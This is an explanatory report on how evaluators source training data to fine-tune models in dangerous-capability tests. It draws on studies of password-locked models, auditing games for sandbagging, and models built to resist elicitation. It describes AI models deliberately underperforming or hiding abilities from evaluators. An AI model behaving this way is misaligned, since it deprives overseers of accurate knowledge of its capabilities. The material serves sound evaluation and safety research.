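# Sourcing Training Data for Elicitation Fine-Tuning on Expert and Hazardous Tasks

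## What elicitation fine-tuning is and why its training data are scarce

Elicitation fine-tuning is further training that an evaluator gives an AI model before testing it, to bring out abilities that prompting alone does not show. Evaluators use it in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, produce a biological or chemical weapon, or do comparable harm. The training usually needs examples of the task done well, and these are scarce when only a few experts can do the task or when it is dangerous to write down. The way evaluators obtain the examples affects what the resulting score means.

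Developers of the most capable models publish judgements that rest on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models of the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none of them reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It is harder to show that a model falls short of a threshold than to show that it reaches one. A model that completes a task without a leaked answer can do the task, but a model that fails may only have been given a poor prompt.

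Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model, called the target model, can find the error in a protocol for a routine protein assay. One dilution step is off by a factor of ten, which will make the final readings useless. The evaluator pastes the protocol into a prompt and asks what is wrong. The model returns a page of sensible remarks about pipetting and replicates but never mentions the dilution. It may be unable to do the task, or it may have treated the question as a request for general feedback and would have found the error if something had led it to check the quantities step by step. In the second case, the model has a latent capability, which is an ability it does not show under ordinary prompting. Under-elicitation is the resulting measurement error, in which the model scores below what it can do because the evaluation method failed to bring the ability out.

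The error can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The institute itself lists better prompts, tools, repeated sampling, and scaffolds (programs that guide the model through a task). Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself.

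### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator trains the target model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. For the protocol task, a demonstration pairs a different faulty protocol with a good answer, consisting of the checks a competent biologist would make, the step where the figures become inconsistent, and the correction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each word of the answer more probable given the protocol and the words before it. After enough examples, the model should approach an unfamiliar protocol in the same way.

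When a task takes many steps, a model learns little from the final answer alone. The demonstration has to be a trajectory, which records each action and what came back from the environment. For example, a trajectory might record a biologist opening the supplier's data sheet, reading off the stock concentration, running the calculation, getting a number that does not match the protocol, and going back a step.

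Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on scores instead of demonstrations. The model makes many attempts at each protocol, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader can be an automatic test, a rubric, a person or another model. Here, a program that checks whether the answer names the faulty step would be enough to start with. RL does not need worked answers, but it still needs tasks, a trustworthy grader, and a model that sometimes succeeds, because if every attempt in a batch fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

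*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens of data. A modest amount of later training may therefore reveal an ability instead of creating one. If a model already has the facts about protein assays, a few demonstrations may be enough to change what it does with them. The distinction between revealing and creating an ability is not clean, though, because a few hundred protocols with dilution errors would also teach a model that errors tend to occur in dilutions.

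How much fine-tuning is appropriate depends on the threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and what skill, money, computing power and data they would have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two actors for chemical and biological weapons. One is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top-tier programmes. The team could plausibly collect training data and fine-tune a model whose weights it had obtained, but the first actor is much less likely to do so.

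Where a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the means can fine-tune the model, and OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss model for that reason before releasing it. The case for fine-tuning is less obvious when the developer keeps the weights private, since a test that gives the model more help than any attacker could may overstate the risk. METR (2024), which evaluates models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, gives two reasons for it in its guidelines for capability elicitation. First, nobody can put a firm upper bound on what a large population of users will achieve with clever prompts and tools, so evaluators need some margin. Second, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

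### Why demonstrations are scarce

Any competent laboratory scientist could write demonstrations for the protein assay, but few people could write them for the tasks that most concern evaluators. Anthropic ties its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a footnote in the policy gives "hundreds" as an example). An evaluator would need to find some of these specialists and get their consent, and in many cases their employers' consent too.

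Each example also takes a long time to produce. The hardest tasks in METR's suite for testing autonomous capabilities take experienced humans up to a week, and METR notes that it has only a few tasks at the difficult end. One expert would need about two years to produce a hundred week-long demonstrations, not counting the time to check them. The number of demonstrations needed is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that SFT needs more demonstrations than evaluators can supply before the ability appears.

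Training data for hazardous tasks can themselves be dangerous, unlike a corrected protocol for a protein assay. The correct worked answer may be exactly the document that a malicious reader lacks, and a training set would hold many such answers in one place. The law can also restrict writing them down. The grounds on which Anthropic may redact its published risk reports include export controls, national security restrictions, and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. These grounds would seem to apply more strongly to step-by-step demonstrations than to reports about a model's abilities.

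Finally, the model may already be better at the task than the people available to demonstrate it. In its post, Redwood Research worries that a model might perform better by following "inhuman strategies" than by imitating human demonstrations. For example, a biologist reads a protocol from top to bottom and checks whatever looks odd. A model might do better by comparing every quantity with every other, in which case training it on the biologist's habits could lower its score. Hiring more biologists would not help, because no human would write the demonstrations that would bring out the model's best performance.

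Evaluators draw on three sources of training data. The first is demonstrations written by human experts, either of the hazardous task or of a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills. The second is synthetic data, which a program or model writes or alters. This includes self-generated data, which evaluators sample from the target model and usually filter with a grader. The third is the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Fine-tuning the target model on these outputs is called distillation. Evaluators who use it risk measuring imported capability, which is performance that came from the teacher or the data and was not in the target model before training.

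### What guidelines and policies require

METR's guidelines, from March 2024, are the most explicit on fine-tuning. METR asks evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and "general agency", and then to sort the remaining failures. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a model may submit its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators should fix these failures wherever they appear, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as a lack of domain knowledge, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should make a good-faith effort to train them away on a separate development set, then leave any that recur in the test uncorrected. Other failures fall between these two types because correcting them helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

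METR counts failures that come from a model's disposition as spurious, and one sign of such a failure is that attentive people with no expertise in the subject can detect and correct it. For example, a model that stops reading the protocol halfway needs demonstrations of thoroughness, which almost anyone can write or check, while one that doesn't know what concentration the assay requires needs data from a biologist. METR's minimum is therefore feasible, and the scarcity of experts begins to matter with the real failures, for which METR asks only for a best effort.

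METR also rules out training on solutions to the test tasks and suggests building a separate set of training tasks. An evaluator can check the whole procedure by running it on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month. It warns that the result may still be too low if evaluators mistake fixable failures for real ones, or too high if they mistake real failures for fixable ones. METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

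The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more formal standing. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission was to begin enforcing the underlying rules. The Code's provisions on elicitation, which appear in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test, including sandbagging (performing below its ability in an evaluation). The appendix lists fine-tuning as an example, alongside prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding and test-time compute (the computing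 power a model may spend on an answer).

The list begins with "such as", so it does not by itself require anyone to fine-tune. But signatories must also at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. If the scenario includes someone able to fine-tune the model, a provider that tests only with prompts would struggle to show that it had met this standard. Appendix 3.2 sets no rule on where the training data should come from. The Code comes closest in its glossary entry on internal validity, which mentions keeping test data out of training.

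Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a PhD relevant to the risk or three years of work in a directly relevant field. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. That is enough time to fine-tune a model on existing demonstrations, but not to commission demonstrations of week-long tasks unless many experts work at once. Under the Code, teams should also have a budget for finding refusals that artificially lower the score, and access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version, which lacks most of the usual training to refuse.

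An evaluator who can only send queries to a model cannot fine-tune it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access partly because fine-tuning lets auditors search for harmful dormant capabilities. As far as they could tell from public information, outside audits of proprietary frontier models had until then relied mainly on queries.

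The companies' own policies leave the method open. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, contains no elicitation method and no requirement to fine-tune. The word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog entry for the October 2024 revision. In that revision, Anthropic replaced specifics, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to publishing capability evaluations and their results in regular risk reports, but it sets no standard for how hard the evaluators must have tried.

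The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* acknowledged that fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements might better elicit a model's capabilities. Version 2, from April 2025, names research categories in which OpenAI is still developing its threat models and elicitation techniques. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do. It also describes OpenAI's plan to combine scalable evaluations with less frequent "Deep Dives". OpenAI justified the scalable tests by saying that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Expert demonstrations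 that take months to collect do not suit that schedule unless evaluators can reuse them from one model to the next.

Developers had published little about their elicitation practices when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight of them against the Code in November 2025. It found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind reported scaffolding, tools, prompting and repeated attempts. Anthropic reported similar techniques and used helpful-only models in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI's "custom post-training" was the closest to elicitation fine-tuning. The GPT-5 system card gave helpful-only variants as an example of this but did not specify which evaluations had used them.

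## Deciding what the training data must supply

Before collecting data, an evaluator has to find out why the target model fails, because each cause calls for different examples. A hundred expert corrections of faulty assay protocols will do little for a model that already spots the errors but writes its answers in a form the grader rejects. The evaluator must then decide which sources of data a realistic attacker could match, how many examples to collect, how good they must be, and how much of the task they must cover. The best evidence on quantity, quality and coverage comes from experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities, although those experiments leave out some failures that evaluators meet in practice.

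### Finding the cause of failure

A model may fail a task because it refuses, formats its answer incorrectly, can't operate its tools, lacks knowledge, or reasons badly. Reading a sample of failed attempts takes little effort and usually exposes the first three problems. In a format failure, for example, the model might identify the faulty dilution in its third paragraph but leave blank the answer line that the grader reads. In a tool failure, the transcript contains malformed commands, or the model ignores the tool's output. The evaluator can confirm a tool failure by running the tool by hand and pasting the output into the prompt. If the model then solves the task, it needs training data on using the tool, not more data on biology.

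Missing knowledge and weak reasoning are harder to tell apart, since both produce wrong answers. One check is to put the relevant fact in the prompt. If the model finds the dilution error once it has the correct working concentration, it lacked that fact or could not recall it. If it still misses the error, weak reasoning is the more likely cause.

A success on this check does not count as elicitation, because the prompt supplied part of the capability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains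 a French–English dictionary is not.

Repeated sampling also helps show whether a model can do the reasoning. A model that finds the error in three attempts out of a hundred can sometimes put the steps together, and RL can make those successes more frequent. If it never succeeds in a thousand attempts, the evaluator will probably need demonstrations.

An attempt can also fail for several reasons at once. A model that cannot open the supplier's data sheet never reaches the calculation, so its transcripts contain no evidence about its arithmetic. It therefore makes sense to correct refusals, formats and tool use, then test again before paying experts.

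### Telling a latent ability from a missing one

Even after these checks, the evaluator may not know whether an ability is absent or latent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that two models can start from the same score although only one has the ability. They propose measuring how much a model must absorb from the training data to improve.

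The measurement uses the model's loss on each example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. In bits, a loss of 8 means that the model gave the answer a probability of 1 in 256, and a loss near zero means that it already expected the answer. The evaluator records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, and afterwards compares these losses with the trained model's average loss on fresh examples. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of the differences:

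EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Suppose the losses on four examples are 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and L is 1 bit. The EDL is 7 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 bits, of which 7 come from the first example. A model that had to learn the subject from scratch would keep gaining information from many more examples.

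Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to explain how one example can have such a large effect. A learner is choosing among m possible rules for answering, and a single example fits only one of them, so it removes log m bits of uncertainty, however short the answer is. For instance, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?". The model can already produce all three, and one demonstration is enough to show it which kind of reply the evaluator wants.

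The empirical results fit this account. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

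Before commissioning a large training set, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on a handful of examples and see how much its score improves. A large gain suggests that the model has a latent ability. However, Donoway and colleagues note that models learn the format of an answer faster than its substance, so an early gain may reflect format alone. They recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the examples may have been poor or too narrow.

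### Fixing the threat model

The threat model determines which data sources are fair. If attackers can only prompt the model, the evaluator wants to know what some prompt could bring out. Fine-tuning then stands in for the best prompt that nobody has found yet, so the demonstrations should change how the model answers without teaching it the subject. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability suits this case. They acknowledge that it leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which people with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service could exploit. If the threat model includes such people, data that teach the model something new are also fair, provided the attackers could obtain them.

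Redwood Research describes bounding what human attackers could elicit as a comparison of labour and skills. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's policy could hire recent PhDs to write demonstrations, so an evaluator who hires similar people roughly matches that team. For the actor with an undergraduate science degree, a fairer training set would draw on textbooks, published protocols and the outputs of models anyone can query. Demonstrations by world-leading specialists would probably overstate what that actor could achieve.

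The attacker's budget matters less when the concern is sandbagging, because the model may be withholding the ability. The evaluator can then use the best demonstrations available, as long as they do not teach the model an ability it lacked.

Cost also limits how many threat models an evaluator can cover. Redwood Research notes that developers can use one helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities, whereas capability-specific fine-tuning trains the model on a particular dangerous task. An evaluator who fine-tunes for five tasks may need five datasets.

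### Evidence from password-locked models

It is normally impossible to tell how much of a model's ability an elicitation method has missed, because nobody knows the true figure. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities on purpose. They started with a strong model and a weak one, and collected both models' answers to the same problems. They then trained the strong model on two sets of examples:

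- problem → weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → strong model's answer

The password-locked model's score with the password is the ceiling. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how close its score came to that ceiling.

For code and mathematics, the strong models were DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters, and the weak model was Pythia-1B. The researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final testing. The table below shows the results of SFT on good demonstrations for the four main tasks.

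| Task | Problems | Source of good demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance; scores came close to the ceiling |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | GPT-4 | As for writing code |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Reference critiques | A few demonstrations gave most of the gain, but scores stayed well below the ceiling |
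| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Correct answers | Recovering most of the performance took a few hundred examples; scores came close to the ceiling |

On the three tasks that require longer answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) attributed the different result on MMLU to answer length. Each multiple-choice item provides roughly one token (a word or piece of a word) of information, whereas a worked solution contains many. For an evaluator with little expert time, a few complete solutions may be more useful than a long list of correct options.

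#### Quality

When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good demonstrations with answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below its own best performance, however many answers they used. They suggest that the locked model had difficulty imitating Llama 7B completely, including its errors. They also argued that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

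Even correct demonstrations can fail to elicit a model's full ability. The reference critiques explained well what was wrong with a piece of code, but training the locked model on them left a large gap between it and the strong model. The strong model had learned to write critiques through RL, which worked better than imitating the references. Training the locked model on the strong model's critiques nearly closed the gap. An evaluator can test whether expert demonstrations have the same problem by checking whether the trained model reproduces the expert's steps on new problems or only the expert's style.

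Some of the improvement did not depend on the quality of the data. Training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, perhaps because any further training disturbs the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for only a small part of their main results.

#### Coverage

Experts may be available for only part of a subject. To simulate this, the researchers trained the model on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one branch of mathematics, one level of difficulty or one group of MMLU subjects, and tested it on the others. This usually restored the model's abilities across all domains, even when each domain had its own password. In one experiment, they locked a model on both code and mathematics, and demonstrations of one also restored performance on the other. Transfer on MMLU varied by subject.

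They also tried demonstrations from a domain that they had left out of the locking, but these helped little. The lock had spread to that domain anyway, and examples from it were no more efficient than the others. Data from outside the tasks where the model underperforms therefore offer no obvious advantage.

Coverage matters more when the model has to learn something. In another toy model, Donoway and colleagues consider a task with n separate concepts, where the learner must see each concept at least once and examples arrive at random. Seeing them all takes about n log n examples on average. If the protein assay had ten kinds of error, the learner would need about 29 random protocols on average by the exact formula, and with fifty kinds it would need about 225. Experts who choose which errors to demonstrate need fewer. The toy model is a simplification, and its assumption that one example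 per concept is enough is optimistic. Still, it explains why a data set large enough to bring out a latent ability may be far too small to teach an ability the model lacks.

#### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested the case where nobody can demonstrate the task but a grader can recognise a correct answer. The model scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Their training methods included expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best of its own attempts, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts.

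RL recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and on critiques, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough. It did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, RL could not find good answers at all. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality helped here, and switching to RL afterward often gave high scores in fewer steps than RL alone.

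RL needs fewer demonstrations but a great deal of grading. A full run of expert iteration used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 graded answers. A program can grade that much code, but a panel of biologists could not grade that many laboratory protocols. Any substitute for the panel must also be reliable. When the researchers used another model's ratings of the code as a finer-grained score, training went faster at first, but performance later declined because the highest-rated code was not always correct.

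#### Limits of the experiments

A password lock may be easier to undo than a natural failure, partly because the researchers added it at the end of training. To check this, they trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

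Greenblatt and colleagues list other differences from real cases. The lock follows one simple rule, while a real model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour deliberately, which may have made it easier to elicit than an ability no one has trained for. They therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about intentional sandbagging. The RL results may also be too favourable, because the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so RL had something to reinforce. Most importantly for the choice of data, every locked model already had the ability, so the experiments do not measure how many examples it takes to supply missing knowledge.

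### A single demonstration on a larger model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested similar ideas on models about ten times larger. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses tools to retrieve a hidden string from a sandboxed computer. The blue team had to find out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, and in the second phase of the game it could also fine-tune them.

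For each task, the blue team took one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving a problem that the target model struggled with. It fine-tuned the target on this transcript for many passes and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. One correct demonstration from the task being tested was enough to recover the full hidden performance of every sandbagging model. Choosing the version by its evaluation score probably inflates the result a little, but the effect was large.

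The team ran out of time before it could train on tool-use tasks, so Oak's result comes from an analysis after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the capture-the-flag exercises, but the password raised its score by only 13 points, so the demonstration did more than undo the lock. Because some models without a lock also improved, a gain is poor evidence of sandbagging.

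A demonstration can also give away the answer. In one of the tasks, noughts and crosses, most of the models reached nearly 100% after training on a single game. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so they could win by repeating the game they had seen.

Demonstrations of other tasks were less reliable. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but Oak, whose underperformance was narrow, gained almost nothing on capture-the-flag exercises from training on other tasks. The strong transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues observed between domains may depend on the model underperforming in all of them for the same reason. When an evaluator suspects a narrow failure, at least one demonstration should come from the suspect task.

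The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, but no sandbagging model improved and scores on most tasks declined, so a model that has stopped refusing may still be performing below its ability. Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had more success, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier experiments often used training data much closer to the evaluation tasks. The remedy again seems to be data from the task itself.

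Taylor and colleagues warn against applying their result too widely. Their tasks had clear correct answers, but for open-ended work such as research it may be impossible to produce a gold-standard demonstration. RL could replace demonstrations if someone can judge the output reliably. Otherwise, evaluators would have to train on tasks they can verify and hope the effect carries over, which did not happen with Oak. Reasoning models also write out long chains of thought before answering, and another model's demonstrations might disrupt the way they reason.

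Work from 2026 supports the basic finding for password-locked models but weakens the case for relying on them as test models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still treats SFT as the most widely used elicitation method, and as a strong one when a few correct demonstrations are available. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training still unlocked a password-locked version of a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, while newer kinds of test model resisted it better. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied eleven password-locked models alongside harder cases, and its method reached its limit on a "circuit-broken" model, which has a second layer of protection on top of the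 lock. RL-based elicitation can also fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models that resisted it in biosecurity and AI research tasks.

### Choosing data by cause of failure

The table below is a starting point for an evaluator who has read the failed attempts and decided on the threat model. The entries on sandbagging and weak reasoning draw on the experiments above. The entries on format, tools and knowledge rest more on judgement, because no password-locked model fails for these reasons alone.

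| Cause of failure | Data to collect first | If the score stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | None; ask the developer for a helpful-only version and test again | Treat it as possible sandbagging |
| Possible sandbagging | One to a few correct demonstrations of the evaluated task, kept separate from the test items | Add demonstrations from each part of the task where the model may be underperforming |
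| Wrong format | A few harmless examples in the required format, which non-experts can write | Check the grader for correct answers that it rejects |
| Poor tool use | Trajectories of harmless tasks with the same tools | Add trajectories from a task closer to the real one |
| Missing knowledge | Expert or published material on every part of the subject, if the attacker could obtain it | Look for gaps in coverage before adding more of the same |
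| Weak reasoning, with some successes | Varied tasks and a reliable grader, for RL | Add a few complete worked solutions, then return to RL |
| Weak reasoning, with no successes | Complete worked solutions in a style the model can imitate | Try easier versions of the task, then RL |

An evaluator with neither a good demonstration nor a grader can only train the model on related tasks that someone can check. Such training helped Oak little, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

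## Commissioning demonstrations from human experts

When the target model needs complete worked solutions and nobody has published suitable ones, the evaluator can pay experts to write them. Developers already do this for commercial training. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The detailed accounts of how to commission such work come mostly from people who build benchmarks. Most of their procedure also applies to demonstrations, but a demonstration must include the steps to the answer, while a benchmark needs only a question and a way to recognise a correct answer.

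### An authoring process for laboratory protocols

TroubleshootingBench is a set of questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong. OpenAI built it to test gpt-oss rather than train it, but its authoring process would also suit demonstrations. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI recruited people with a PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and at least a year of laboratory experience. Each wrote out step-by-step protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, including all the equipment and reagents. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change at least several steps significantly.

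The experts then wrote three short-answer questions for each protocol. They introduced an error into one step and described what would happen to the experiment. The errors concerned tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample. The experts submitted more than 100 protocols. After they checked one another's work, OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with 156 questions.

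Twelve other PhD holders answered one question from each protocol. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an 80th-percentile score of 36.4% for this group. Such a low score makes the method harder to adapt to training data. If most qualified people get a question wrong, a second expert cannot confirm the answer by solving it independently, and can only judge whether the question writer's explanation is convincing. The writer would therefore have to give that explanation in full, including the other causes they considered and the observation that ruled each one out.

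### Specifying the task and choosing the experts

The evaluator should first specify what a complete answer must include. For the faulty protein assay, the specification might require the expert to name the wrong step, show the calculation for the correct dilution, predict the error's effect on the readings, and write the corrected instruction. Without a specification, one biologist might submit a page of reasoning and another a single number, and the model would train on both.

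Catching bad tasks early saves money. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process for creating a benchmark of 100 software tasks. The researchers work for Toptal, whose freelance network supplied the task authors. Each task author first submitted a short draft containing the exact version of the code, the request, and a plan for grading the result. A reviewer had to approve the draft before the author built anything, and drafts that were almost good enough were rejected. Reviewers also rejected drafts that prescribed how to do the work, lacked a grading plan, or proposed a problem the author had not solved. The most common recorded reason for rejecting submitted tasks was an untested reference solution.

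Benchmark builders vet experts in several ways. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, required at least four years of experience, a strong résumé, a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a trial in which a senior specialist reviewed each candidate's work, and the project dropped those whose work was weak or inconsistent. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offers to pay for an assessment task of 15 minutes to 8 hours. A trial seems more useful than a CV here, since some people who do a task well cannot explain it on paper. Thirty-nine experts helped write tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 17 had work in the final set, although that set was also selected for difficulty.

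Experience with the exact task matters as much as general qualifications. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories to fix the same issues. On one issue, a maintainer earned full marks in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that scored 0.25 out of 1. The comparison covers only a handful of issues, but the gap is wide. An evaluator who needs demonstrations of a particular assay should look for people who run that assay, even if their credentials are less impressive. TroubleshootingBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE both follow this principle by asking authors to write about protocols or code they already know.

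### Recording the working

Many benchmarks keep only the expert's finished product. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median request is 148 words and the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The solutions do not show which files the engineer read first or which attempts failed, so they cannot serve as trajectories.

METR's contractors worked in the same environment as the AI agents, with their screens and audio recorded. METR did this to time the work and prevent cheating, but the same setup would also capture a trajectory. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes a system built to collect training data, in which experts operate applications remotely through a shared recorder. The project also used programs to explore the applications automatically, but these often missed operations that serve a particular goal, and their action sequences could be fragmented or noisy.

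A recording of an expert's actions leaves out the reasons for them. A biologist who opens a supplier's data sheet, for example, should explain that she is checking the stock concentration because every later dilution depends on it. Experts can talk while they work or annotate the recording soon afterwards, before they forget the explanations they considered and rejected.

The recording also needs editing. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of their recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. An editor can cut most of this. Mistakes that the expert noticed and corrected are worth keeping, because the model will make mistakes too.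 After editing, someone should replay the actions in a fresh environment to make sure they still lead to the answer. In a similar check, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) had an AI agent run each task from start to finish before any human reviewer saw it.

### Checking, screening and separating the data

A second expert can check a demonstration by reading it or by redoing the task. Redoing the task costs more but can expose gaps that a reader would fill in without noticing. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had experts do 96 of its tasks from scratch, a fifth of the total. These experts had neither written nor reviewed the tasks. Minor problems turned up in 10% of the 96, and the corrections were applied to the rest of the set. The tasks took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours that experts had estimated.

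Reviewers need vetting as well. For *DigiData* (2025), a set of recorded trajectories for controlling mobile phones, more than 100 contractors practised on other datasets and then took a qualification test based on examples the research team had already marked. Two contractors reviewed each trajectory, which counted as successful only if both agreed. Familiarity with the work improves reviews too. When METR had people score fixes to its own code, different contractors' scores correlated at 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. One reviewer who knows the exact procedure may be more useful than two with a general background in the field.

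Experts sometimes have an AI model do the work. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, acknowledged that some contractors had been caught doing this. The company requires time-tracking software partly to prevent it. In an ordinary training project, this mainly wastes money. In elicitation, it means that training on the demonstration becomes distillation from an unknown teacher, and the model could pick up new capabilities from that teacher. Vrdoljak and colleagues allowed authors to use AI to set up the environment but not for the idea or the solution. A screen recording makes such a rule easier to enforce.

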